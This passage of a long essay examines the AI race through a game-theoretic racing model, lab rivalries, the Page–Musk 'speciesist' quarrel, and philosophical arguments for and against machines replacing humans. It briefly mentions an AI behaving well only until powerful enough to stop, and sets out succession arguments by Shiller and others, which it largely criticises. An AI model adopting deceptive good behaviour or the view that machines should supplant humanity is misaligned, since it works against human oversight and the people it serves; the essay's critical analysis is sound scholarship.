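The inequality does not specify how large *d* is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. All three researchers worked on the risks of advanced AI, and they published the model two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

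Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In one of the three cases Armstrong and colleagues considered, teams know nobody's skill, not even their own. Taking less care over safety gives a team a better chance of winning, but also a greater chance of ruining a victory it would have had anyway. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with μ = 1 therefore both choose 0.5.

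When each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When everybody's skill is public, the risk depends on the leader's margin. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could catch up only by abandoning safety altogether. The best team still wins, but at that safety level there is a 70% chance of disaster.

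Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's skill known | Each knows its own | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then helps less relative to skill. It also falls when the teams dislike one another less. More surprisingly, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

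These percentages illustrate how easily *d* can outweigh good intentions, though they are not forecasts. If no team knows any team's skill, and μ and enmity are both 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. With those figures in the inequality and a one-in-three chance of winning, entry does not help even if the newcomer's own risk started at zero.

The model leaves out the claim that founders relied on most, that some teams are more careful by temperament. All its teams have the same enmity and would make the same choice in the same position. The closest equivalent to a careful team would be one with low enmity, which would rather lose than win dangerously. A team that enters because it cannot bear Google winning is unlikely to have low enmity.

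Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged other simplifications, such as assuming that teams have either exact knowledge or none and that all are equally hostile to one another. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, commenters suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that a team may need some safety to make its system work. An AI that ignores instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell. Where safety and usefulness go together, competition can improve both, but customer complaints would come too late if a system behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop.

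The model also treats the first AI as decisive. If several companies reach similar abilities at about the same time, as Hanson expected, it matters less which one finishes first. That would weaken both the incentive to cut corners and the case for entering the race.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The three authors recommended building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims and merging projects. People in the field had a chance to try some of this when the Future of Life Institute brought them together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. All three founders of DeepMind were on the organising committee. Attendees included Musk, Sutskever, Bostrom, Armstrong, Yudkowsky, Vinge, Hanson and Richard Sutton.

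One session covered how and when people might create human-level AI. Another, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom and Musk among its speakers and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky on its panel. Others covered jobs and the law. No session on the programme addressed whether to build such machines. The conference instead produced an open letter and a list of research priorities for making AI beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for such research soon afterwards.

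It made sense for the two sides to agree on this. Yudkowsky could support safety research because he expected disaster without it, and Hassabis could support it without slowing down. In the inequality, research that everybody can use lowers both *R* and *r* without requiring another competitor. But it did nothing to keep competitors out, and by the end of the year Musk and Sutskever had helped found one.

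In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, which produced the 23 principles listed in its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). They call for funding safety research alongside investment in AI, and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Superintelligence should serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Under the fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This is less ambitious than the title, because it doesn't limit how fast teams can race. The principle opposing an "arms race" covers only autonomous weapons.

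Hassabis and Musk both signed the Asilomar AI Principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, Facebook and Apple as supporters. So leaders at the main competitors publicly accepted that racing could make AI less safe. They did not say what would count as cutting corners on safety or who would check.

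The racing model shows why a promise may not hold. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies with μ = 1, neither knows its skill, and both promise full safety. Each then has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. If one secretly lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins the race about 60% of the time and builds a successful AI about 54% of the time, despite the extra danger. The other team has the same incentive, and each has reason to suspect the other of cheating. Joy had wanted inspectors for this reason, but the Asilomar principles relied on goodwill, and Musk's emails show that there was little of it between the people involved.

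### One careful laboratory after another

Mallaby describes what followed as a competition over safety. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to be more responsible than DeepMind. Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Musk started xAI in 2023 after more than a decade of warning about AI. Each group could point to the carelessness of those before it, but it also gave the others another rival to worry about. The groups also needed money from larger companies. OpenAI got $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and Anthropic accepted investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google within about two years of its founding.

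OpenAI angered Hassabis and ended any hope of putting the best people on one team. But that hope had depended on everyone else agreeing to stay out, and companies were already competing. In Hinton's 2012 auction, Google outbid Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind itself.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is better evidence that entry made others hurry. According to the LessWrong review, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Anthropic had built a similar product but not released it. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its product. Google, which had language models but had not made them central to its plans, then hurried out its own chatbot. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

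Anthropic had been careful in this case, but its existence still helped start a rush. OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do, regardless of Anthropic's intentions.

Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer disagrees, arguing that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have cooperated on nuclear weapons. Mallaby also told Persuasion that builders who fear AI differ from everybody else only in degree, since people have always accepted risks from new technology and would otherwise still live in caves. That justifies taking some risks, but not adding another competitor, which may increase the danger without speeding up benefits that people would have had anyway.

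The argument is probably stronger than the record suggests. The downsides of new companies entering the field are easy to see, because anyone can count competitors and track how fast they release models. The main benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that has not happened, which nobody can measure. Careful newcomers also had a real chance of getting to the front. By July 2026, Musk, who owned a competing company, was calling Anthropic the leader in AI.

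Musk said so in an interview with *The Economist*. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he also said he had backed OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's near-monopoly, but that its founding and Anthropic's later split from it sped up the race. He had reason to speak badly of OpenAI, since a jury had found in May that he brought his claims against it too late. But he was also admitting that his own decision had backfired.

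Musk did not conclude that he should have stayed out. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes him as saying "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so one could be sad about it or "join the club". In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the interview, he adds that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one, because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. He still believed that somebody would build advanced AI regardless, but he no longer justified taking part by saying he would be more careful than the others.

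Musk did propose a way to make the companies more careful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted them to talk every few weeks and to give one another a week or two with each new model before its release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem the others had found. In the racing model, teams can take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But those teams can't catch one another cutting corners, and Musk's proposal would give the companies a way to do so.

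## What Larry Page and Elon Musk said to each other

Elon Musk told a jury in April 2026 that Larry Page had once called him a speciesist, a story that Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described as "oft-told". A speciesist gives a being's interests less weight only because of its species, and Page was accusing Musk of doing this to machines. Musk says the accusation is the reason OpenAI exists. Page has not given his own version in public, and most of the published versions come from Musk.

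### The party in Napa Valley

The earliest detailed account comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who attended a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that he and Page discussed over dinner whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours as more and more people gathered to listen.

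Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life would have to become digital to spread through the galaxy. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon and not carbon. Tegmark calls Page's position "digital utopianism" and traces it to Moravec.

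For their December 2023 *New York Times* article, Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who had been at the party. In their account, the two men argued near a fire pit by the pool, and Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, spoke in a whisper. He expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Many listeners seemed amused and went to bed thinking they had heard another esoteric Silicon Valley party debate.

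Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) tells a similar story in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, but sets the quarrel in 2013, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley.

Musk himself told the story at least three times in 2023: to the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April (quoted in Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*), to David Faber in May (transcribed by CNBC, 2023), and to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November (quoted in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*, Mollman, 2023). He told it again under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Indian Express printed part of that testimony, and *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015.

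| Account | Date of the quarrel | Place | Witnesses | What Page reportedly said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | Party in Napa Valley | Tegmark and a growing crowd | Digital life is the natural next step, and freeing it will almost certainly turn out well; "specieist" |
| Musk to Carlson, April 2023 (Futurism) | Before OpenAI | Talks at Page's house | "There were witnesses", whom Musk did not name | He wanted a "digital god"; "speciesist" |
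| Musk to Faber, May 2023 (CNBC) | Before OpenAI | Talks at Page's house | None named | "Specist", for preferring human to machine consciousness |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday | Party in Napa Valley | None named | Machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution; "specist" |
| Musk to Fridman, November 2023 (Mollman) | Before OpenAI | Talks at Page's house | None named | "Speciesist", for being pro-human |
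| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | July 2015 | Party in Napa Valley | Some of more than 30 guests | Intelligences will compete and the best will win; "specieist" |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 (The Indian Express, Roytburg) | 2015 | Not given | None named | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived; "speciesist" |

### Who can confirm it

Only Tegmark and the guests who spoke to the *Times* can confirm the insult without relying on Musk. One of those guests may have been Tegmark, in which case the story could have as few as two sources besides Musk. The *Times* uses Tegmark's unusual spelling, "specieist", which suggests its reporters had at least read his book.

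Tegmark was not a neutral observer. Musk had pledged money for AI safety research six months before the party, at a conference that Tegmark's institute organised, and he calls Tegmark a friend in the CNBC interview. But Tegmark also liked Page. He describes Page as thoughtful and soft-spoken, and admits that Page seemed outnumbered that night. Tegmark published his account six years before the Carlson interview, when Musk had no lawsuit that it could help.

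Isaacson does not say who told him about the 2013 quarrel. Musk is the most likely source, since he gave Isaacson long interviews and has the best lines in the dialogue. Other outlets repeated the biography's account. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* gives the same date and the same words, so it adds no new evidence. Slashdot, summarising David Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay on the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", wrongly puts the conversation in 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.

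It is more likely that Isaacson has the wrong year than that Page and Musk had the same argument at two parties. Tegmark gives an exact date, and Isaacson puts other events in the wrong order. He writes that Musk attended the only meeting of a safety council that Google had set up for DeepMind, decided it was worthless, and therefore looked for other ways to counter Google, such as seeing President Obama in May 2015. According to Metz and colleagues, the council met on 14 August 2015, three months after Musk saw Obama. Two arguments are still possible, because Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI with Page almost obsessively, and Tegmark heard Page make the accusation more than once in a single night.

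### From utopia to extinction

The accounts agree much more closely on the insult than on the opinions Page expressed with it. Tegmark portrays Page as an optimist who expects free digital minds to turn out well. In Isaacson's scene, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, and why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable. That argument makes the value of machines depend on whether they are conscious, a question Page had dismissed over dinner with Tegmark. In the *Times* account, Page described a contest, though the winners could include people because he expected them to merge with the machines.

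Musk testified that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and that Page replied this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived.

In April 2023, Musk had told Carlson that Page called him a speciesist after he asked a milder question, about how they were going to make sure humanity was okay. A month later he told Faber that Page was "quite cavalier" about AI, and in November he told Fridman that Page did not care about AI safety, "or at least at the time he didn't". Someone can be cavalier about a disaster because he does not expect it, which is different from being content for it to happen. Musk is the only person who claims to have heard Page express the latter view.

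The phrase "digital god" sounds like Musk's own description of what Page wanted, though headlines attributed it to Page. Fortune quotes Musk telling Carlson that Page wanted digital superintelligence, "basically" a digital god, "if you will".

Musk was recalling a conversation from almost eleven years earlier that he had retold many times. He also had a reason to make it dramatic, because he wanted jurors to believe that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to protect humanity from people like Page. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told them that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". Courthouse News reports that Musk spoke in a monotone for much of his testimony and became most animated when he talked about Page. He may well have been sincere, but his memory of the conversation could have changed. The jury rejected his suit because he had brought it too late, so it did not have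 to decide what Page had said.

Tegmark's and Musk's accounts of what Page said could both be accurate. Somebody who is almost certain that AI will turn out well might still give a provocative answer to a hypothetical question about extinction, late at night at a party. But that answer does not follow from Page's other views. If digital and human minds are equally valuable, it would be terrible for machines to kill everybody.

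Musk's view of AI was closer to Page's than the story suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he compared AI to a very smart child that parents can teach to be honest and good but cannot control once it grows up. Moravec and Sutton had used the same comparison to argue that people should accept machine successors.

### What Page has said in public

Page has said little in public that bears on this. In an interview in 2000 he described artificial intelligence as the ultimate version of Google, a search engine that would understand everything on the web and give people exactly what they wanted. He was describing a service for people and did not discuss replacing them.

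A more relevant remark comes from 2014, when, according to Fortune, Page told the broadcaster Charlie Rose at a TED event that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Page said Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called that "a worthy goal". This suggests that Page cared whether humanity survived. He may have been praising a friend, and he could have wanted humans to survive while also refusing to restrain machines for their sake. Still, the remark was recorded in his own words, and it fits Tegmark's account better than it fits Musk's testimony.

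Page did not respond to the *Wall Street Journal* for Price's 2025 essay. His silence is weak evidence that the stories are true, because he rarely comments publicly. Around the time of the party, NDTV carried a profile noting that he had not joined a Google earnings call since 2013 and had faded from public view.

### Whether an insult created OpenAI

According to Roytburg, Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. But Musk had tried to keep Page from controlling AI before the party in 2015. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the purchase. Isaacson writes that the two shut themselves in an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles and spent an hour on Skype with Demis Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase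 in January 2014.

Musk also reportedly offered to absorb DeepMind into Tesla or SpaceX, though the offer does not appear in Isaacson's article. He later tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, so although he objected to Page controlling AI, he did not always object to one company controlling it.

The date of the insult also casts doubt on Musk's claim. Sam Altman emailed Musk to propose a rival to Google on 25 May 2015, nearly eight weeks before the party, and they were discussing its aims in June. If Page first called Musk a speciesist in July, as Tegmark's date and Musk's own testimony suggest, the plan for OpenAI already existed. If Page said it in 2013 instead, the insult came before the plan, but Musk kept staying at Page's house afterward and waited two years before founding a laboratory.

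Still, hearing the head of Google brush aside his fears during the quarrel might well have turned Musk's mild interest in Altman's idea into a commitment of tens of millions of dollars. In May, Musk had said only that the idea was probably worth a conversation. A few weeks after the party, he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and that dinner led to OpenAI.

But Musk would have had a strong reason to commit the money even if Page had been polite. He told Fridman that Google had about two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and "basically infinite money and compute". He gave much the same reason in 2026, according to The News International.

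### The break over Ilya Sutskever

The friendship survived the insult too, at least at first. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, but both attended the August meeting about DeepMind that Musk hosted at SpaceX. Musk himself blames the break on his effort to recruit Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI. Sutskever was among the most sought-after researchers in the field and one of the two students whom Google had acquired with Geoffrey Hinton in the 2012 auction.

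Musk told Fridman that he had competed for Sutskever, "mostly" with Hassabis, and that Sutskever changed his mind several times. In court he said that Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever. Fortune reports that OpenAI recruited him with a salary of $1.9 million and a large signing bonus. Musk told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and refused to see him any more, and he testified that Page never spoke to him again.

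If so, the friendship ended because of OpenAI, after its founders had begun hiring. This account is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering to Musk than one about defending humanity, and because losing a star researcher to a friend would annoy most chief executives. But Page has not publicly given his side of this either.

### How much to believe

There is good evidence that Page and Musk argued about AI in front of other guests in Napa Valley in July 2015, that Page defended digital life as a desirable next step, and that he called Musk a speciesist. Tegmark was there and had no obvious reason to invent the story, and Page has had since 2017 to correct him.

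This was probably the quarrel Isaacson dated to 2013, and it probably made Musk more eager to fund a competitor he was already considering. Page probably also talked about intelligences competing, though that detail depends on what two unnamed guests remembered eight years later.

Musk is the only source for both Page's anger over Sutskever and the claim that Page would have accepted human extinction. The anger is an ordinary reaction that Musk has described consistently since 2023. The remark about extinction is much more serious, and it comes from a man who was suing OpenAI, the company he said the remark had inspired. A better example of a technology executive welcoming the end of humanity is Richard Sutton, who said on the record that he might accept it and explained under what circumstances.

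## Is preferring humans a prejudice?

When Page reportedly called Musk a speciesist, the word was 45 years old and usually referred to how people treat animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970 for a self-published leaflet. As Ryder (2020) recalls in *Speciesism*, he asked why people put themselves in a separate moral class when scientists since Darwin had found no essential biological difference between humans and other animals. He also asked whether people would keep the offspring of a gorilla and a professor of biology in a cage or a cradle. If the Abominable Snowman turned out to be the last Neanderthal, he asked, would we give him a seat at the United Nations or put electrodes in his brain?

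A later edition of the leaflet reached Peter Singer, a young Australian philosopher at Oxford. Singer invited Ryder to co-write a book. Ryder declined but supplied research material, and Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word "speciesism" famous. *Science and Speciesism*, a scholarly account of the idea, quotes Singer calling speciesism "a prejudice or attitude of bias".

Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, had already published the argument behind the word:

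1. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. Any being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests.
3. A being's species, like a person's race, is no reason to give its interests less weight.

Conclusion: it is wrong to discount an animal's suffering because the animal is not human.

Singer argued that beings' interests deserve equal consideration, whatever their abilities. People differ in intelligence and strength too, and if equality depended on such things, nobody could object to a society that favoured everyone with an IQ above 100. Equal consideration does not require identical treatment, since a pig cannot vote and giving it the right to would make no sense. But a mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being tormented. To test whether an experimenter was prejudiced, Singer asked whether they would do the same experiment on an orphaned human infant who was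 no more aware than the animal.

### From animals to machines

If moral status depends on the ability to suffer, it should not matter whether the sufferer is made of flesh. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), Bostrom wrote that "carbon-chauvinism" was objectionable on the same grounds as racism. He and Yudkowsky developed the point in a 2014 book chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if one is made of silicon and the other of carbon. In a companion principle about origins, they held that deliberate design should not affect a machine's moral status, just as in vitro fertilisation does not affect a child's.

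Bostrom and Yudkowsky only ruled out treating two beings differently when their minds are alike. They added that their principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious, and that what a being is made of can still matter if it affects whether the being feels anything.

Both men also spent years warning that machines might wipe out humanity, and they saw no conflict between this warning and the principle. In 2001, directly after declaring substrate irrelevant, Bostrom wrote that people ought not to create new beings they expect will harm existing ones.

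### Three claims in one word

Someone who uses "speciesist" against an opponent of succession is making three claims at once:

- Machines could have moral status.
- If they did, their interests would count as much as similar human interests.
- It would therefore be acceptable for machines to replace humans.

A person can believe that machines could matter as much as humans and still reject replacing humans with them. Norwegians and New Zealanders have equal moral status, which is why New Zealanders may not kill the Norwegians and settle in Norway, even if New Zealanders were happier and better at using the land. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky note, moral status may bring strict protections, such as a right not to be murdered or robbed, which still hold when somebody else could make better use of one's property.

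Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs as Astral Codex Ten, made a similar comparison in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagined an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are far more advanced than us. He bet that even Larry Page would want humanity to win. Alexander did not think this preference was speciesist, and he thought it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He said he would be most willing to accept machine successors if they did not replace us by force.

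The aliens in this story are murderers, though, so the story shows only that people may defend themselves. In some versions of succession nobody dies early, but people have fewer children each generation, perhaps because they prefer the company of machines, until no people are left. Equal status for humans and machines does not rule this out if everyone chooses freely. But it does not make the outcome desirable, because machines that have not been built are not wronged when humans take up room they could have used.

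Fear of machines is not prejudice. People who fear an invasion need not believe that the invaders' lives matter less than their own. Musk accepted the label anyway. *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (spiked, 2023) quotes his interview with Carlson, in which he recalled answering, "I'm fully a speciesist."

The accusation of prejudice would be fairer against people who knew that a machine was conscious and still copied, sold or deleted it as they pleased. They would be disregarding its interests because it was a machine. Correcting this would require them to treat it better, but not to let it replace humans.

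### If only total welfare matters

Adding the premise that only total welfare matters, and not who has it, would make replacement acceptable. Suppose a village has 1,000 people whose lives each contain 50 units of welfare. Replacing them with 1,000 people whose lives each contain 60 would raise the total from 50,000 to 60,000. If nothing else matters, the replacement is an improvement, even if it involves killing the villagers painlessly.

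Most people find this monstrous when the newcomers are human. Anyone who rejects it in that case but accepts it when the newcomers are machines is favoring machines because of what they are made of, which is the mistake that substrate non-discrimination was meant to prevent.

Some philosophers and AI writers accept the premise, or something close to it. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett works from what he calls "standard, common-sense utilitarian principles". He thinks future AIs will probably have moral status and that being made of silicon is no reason to discriminate against them. He has also argued that the usual case for delaying AI rests on an unstated preference for the human species, although he grants that utilitarians could consistently support delay if they feared the machines would not be conscious.

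Singer is also a utilitarian. In a 2009 reply quoted in Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), he called it far-fetched to imagine a fair-minded judge deciding that only removing our species could prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if that were true, he wrote, people should reject their "species instinct" and do what is right. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, went almost as far, writing that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line.

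### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most careful defence of replacement in 2017, and he tried to do it without assuming that only total welfare matters. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so at comparatively little cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
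2. People will be able to design conscious artificial beings whose lives go much better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
3. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort.

Conclusion: once such beings are possible, the good and decent thing is for humanity to let them take its place.

He supports the first premise with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for their own profit. But a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffered from the ruined climate would not have existed without the decision that ruined it. That decision therefore would not leave them worse off than they would have been. If ruining the climate is still wrong, it must be because the future contains worse lives than it could have. Shiller sees no good way to explain why people must avoid making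 the future worse but need not make it better.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of replacing humans. He thinks people may have a right to go on having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely admirable. He argues that if medicine improved humans instead, their bodies would still need farmland. He also argues that replacing humans need not make the world less varied, because designers could make artificial beings far more varied than we are and could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

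He gives up much of his conclusion with that last answer. If small communities of humans would take almost nothing from the artificial beings, nobody has to arrange humanity's extinction, and the remaining dispute is about how many humans there should be.

The argument is weakest in claiming that replacement would harm people comparatively little. They would give up having grandchildren, knowing that no human would carry on their languages, religions and families. Parents already make enormous sacrifices to avoid such losses. Shiller suggests that the last humans could take comfort in their "artificial progeny", but that would comfort only people who already see machines as their children.

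Shiller points out that readers may take his paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its own assumptions by showing where they lead. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, that we could ever recognise them, that anything could replace what is valuable in humans, or that we owe much to future generations. He considers doubt about recognising artificial minds "very reasonable", but warns that a better understanding of the mind might remove it.

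### Loyalty to humans

Bernard Williams, a leading British moral philosopher of the late twentieth century, believed that something valuable in humans was hard to replace, at least from a human point of view. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life, he observed that when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they mobilise everything they can without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are.

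Critics assume that such behaviour depends on a belief that humans are more important than other creatures in the scheme of things. Williams replied that there is no such scheme, and that humans are simply more important *to us*, which is not surprising. He argued that critics who want to replace "human" with properties such as self-awareness have to explain why those properties matter more. If they answer that the universe is just better for containing them, he argued, they are themselves claiming to know what matters in the scheme of things.

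This is also a good reply to the cosmic case for succession. Someone who says the universe would be better off full of machine intelligence is expressing a human preference, which other humans need not share.

Williams's comparison with racism is less convincing. He observed that when racists have to justify themselves, they make up facts about intelligence or character. People who favour humans usually offer no further reason, because for them being human is already the reason. Williams admitted that this did not prove their attitude innocent. As Savulescu objected, a racist could also stop inventing facts and simply say he prefers white people, which would be no better.

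Williams had another reason for separating the two cases, but it applies only to animals. Women and black people could speak for themselves and demand justice, but animals never will, so the only question about animals is how humans should treat them. Intelligent machines could speak for themselves too. Williams anticipated this when he imagined visitors from space. He wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat such visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. His views therefore cannot be used to justify treating conscious machines as tools.

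In Williams's hardest example, the visitors are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expected humans to split into collaborators and resisters, and thought the remaining question would be "Which side are you on?" The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as people in a small nation appeal to national loyalty when a larger one tries to absorb it. Singer answered Williams's question by siding with whatever is right.

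Singer's answer holds only if loyalty is never part of what is right. A mother who feeds her own child before a stranger's is not prejudiced, and she need not think the stranger's child matters less, though it would be wrong for her to take that child's food. People can similarly want their own descendants to have a future, and work for it, while accepting that a conscious machine has the same moral status as they do. This kind of loyalty justifies refusing to step aside for machines, but not cruelty to them.

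How far the loyalty extends depends on what "human" means. Savulescu asked readers to imagine discovering that half of all people had silicon-based bodies. He thought few of us would care, and concluded that species cannot be what matters to us. Grau, who defends Williams, concludes instead that we would still think of these people as human, because in everyday life the word does not refer to a genetic code. If that is right, some machines might eventually count as "one of us". A digital copy of somebody's grandmother would have a better claim than a company's AI system that had never shared a human life.

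### Superman and the superintelligence

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, once found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) argues that Singer failed to show that favouring humans is a mere prejudice. Singer's argument does have a gap, because a creature must be able to feel to have any interests, but it does not follow that everyone's similar interests have equal weight. Someone who thinks a person's pain matters more than a mouse's can agree that both feel pain.

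Kagan also thinks that most of us are not speciesists. In a lecture described on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he used the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he is not human. Kagan thinks people care about whether someone is a *person*, a being with reason and self-awareness. To cover humans who never develop these abilities, he proposed "modal personism", which also gives special weight to anyone who could have been a person. He was not confident that he could defend it.

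Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan had misconstrued his argument. McMahan objected in *On 'Modal Personism'* that Kagan's view would protect very few beings unless he widened it to include everything that might still become a person, in which case it would have implausible implications about abortion.

Kagan's criticism gives people a reason to rank themselves above mice, but not above a conscious machine that could reason and reflect on itself, which would be in the same position as Superman. If persons outrank mice because of their greater abilities, a superintelligence with still greater abilities could outrank persons. Savulescu, who thinks moral status comes in degrees, accepted that smarter people would then have a greater right to live.

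The natural way to avoid this is to treat personhood as a threshold. A professor's skill at logic does not make her life worth more than a bus driver's, because both are well past the point at which someone counts fully. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a machine with the feelings and intelligence of a normal adult as having full moral status, equal to a human's. On a threshold view, intelligence beyond that point would not give the machine any further claim to take our place.

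### Keeping consciousness going

Musk also had an argument that doesn't depend on loyalty to a species. He told Page, in Isaacson's account of their quarrel, that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that people should not let it go out. As far as anyone knows, conscious beings exist only on Earth, so if machines that feel nothing replaced them, there might be no one left anywhere to whom anything mattered.

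Page could accept every value in this argument and disagree with Musk only about whether the machines would be conscious. If somebody proved that they would be, the argument would no longer favour humans, and Musk would have to rely on loyalty instead. The argument also protects the many animals that are probably conscious, since machines that covered the planet with solar panels would get rid of them too.

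Alexander shared Musk's worry. He hoped that any system clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are, but feared that only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness and that such a system would not use them. He also wanted our successors to be separate individuals rather than one vast mind, and to care about art and philosophy. A machine with a single goal would still study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and such a machine might have no use for it.

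He did not expect people to escape the problem by merging with machines. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, he wrote, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. By the time anyone can join a brain to an AI, the brain may likewise be a handicap.

### What researchers know about machine consciousness

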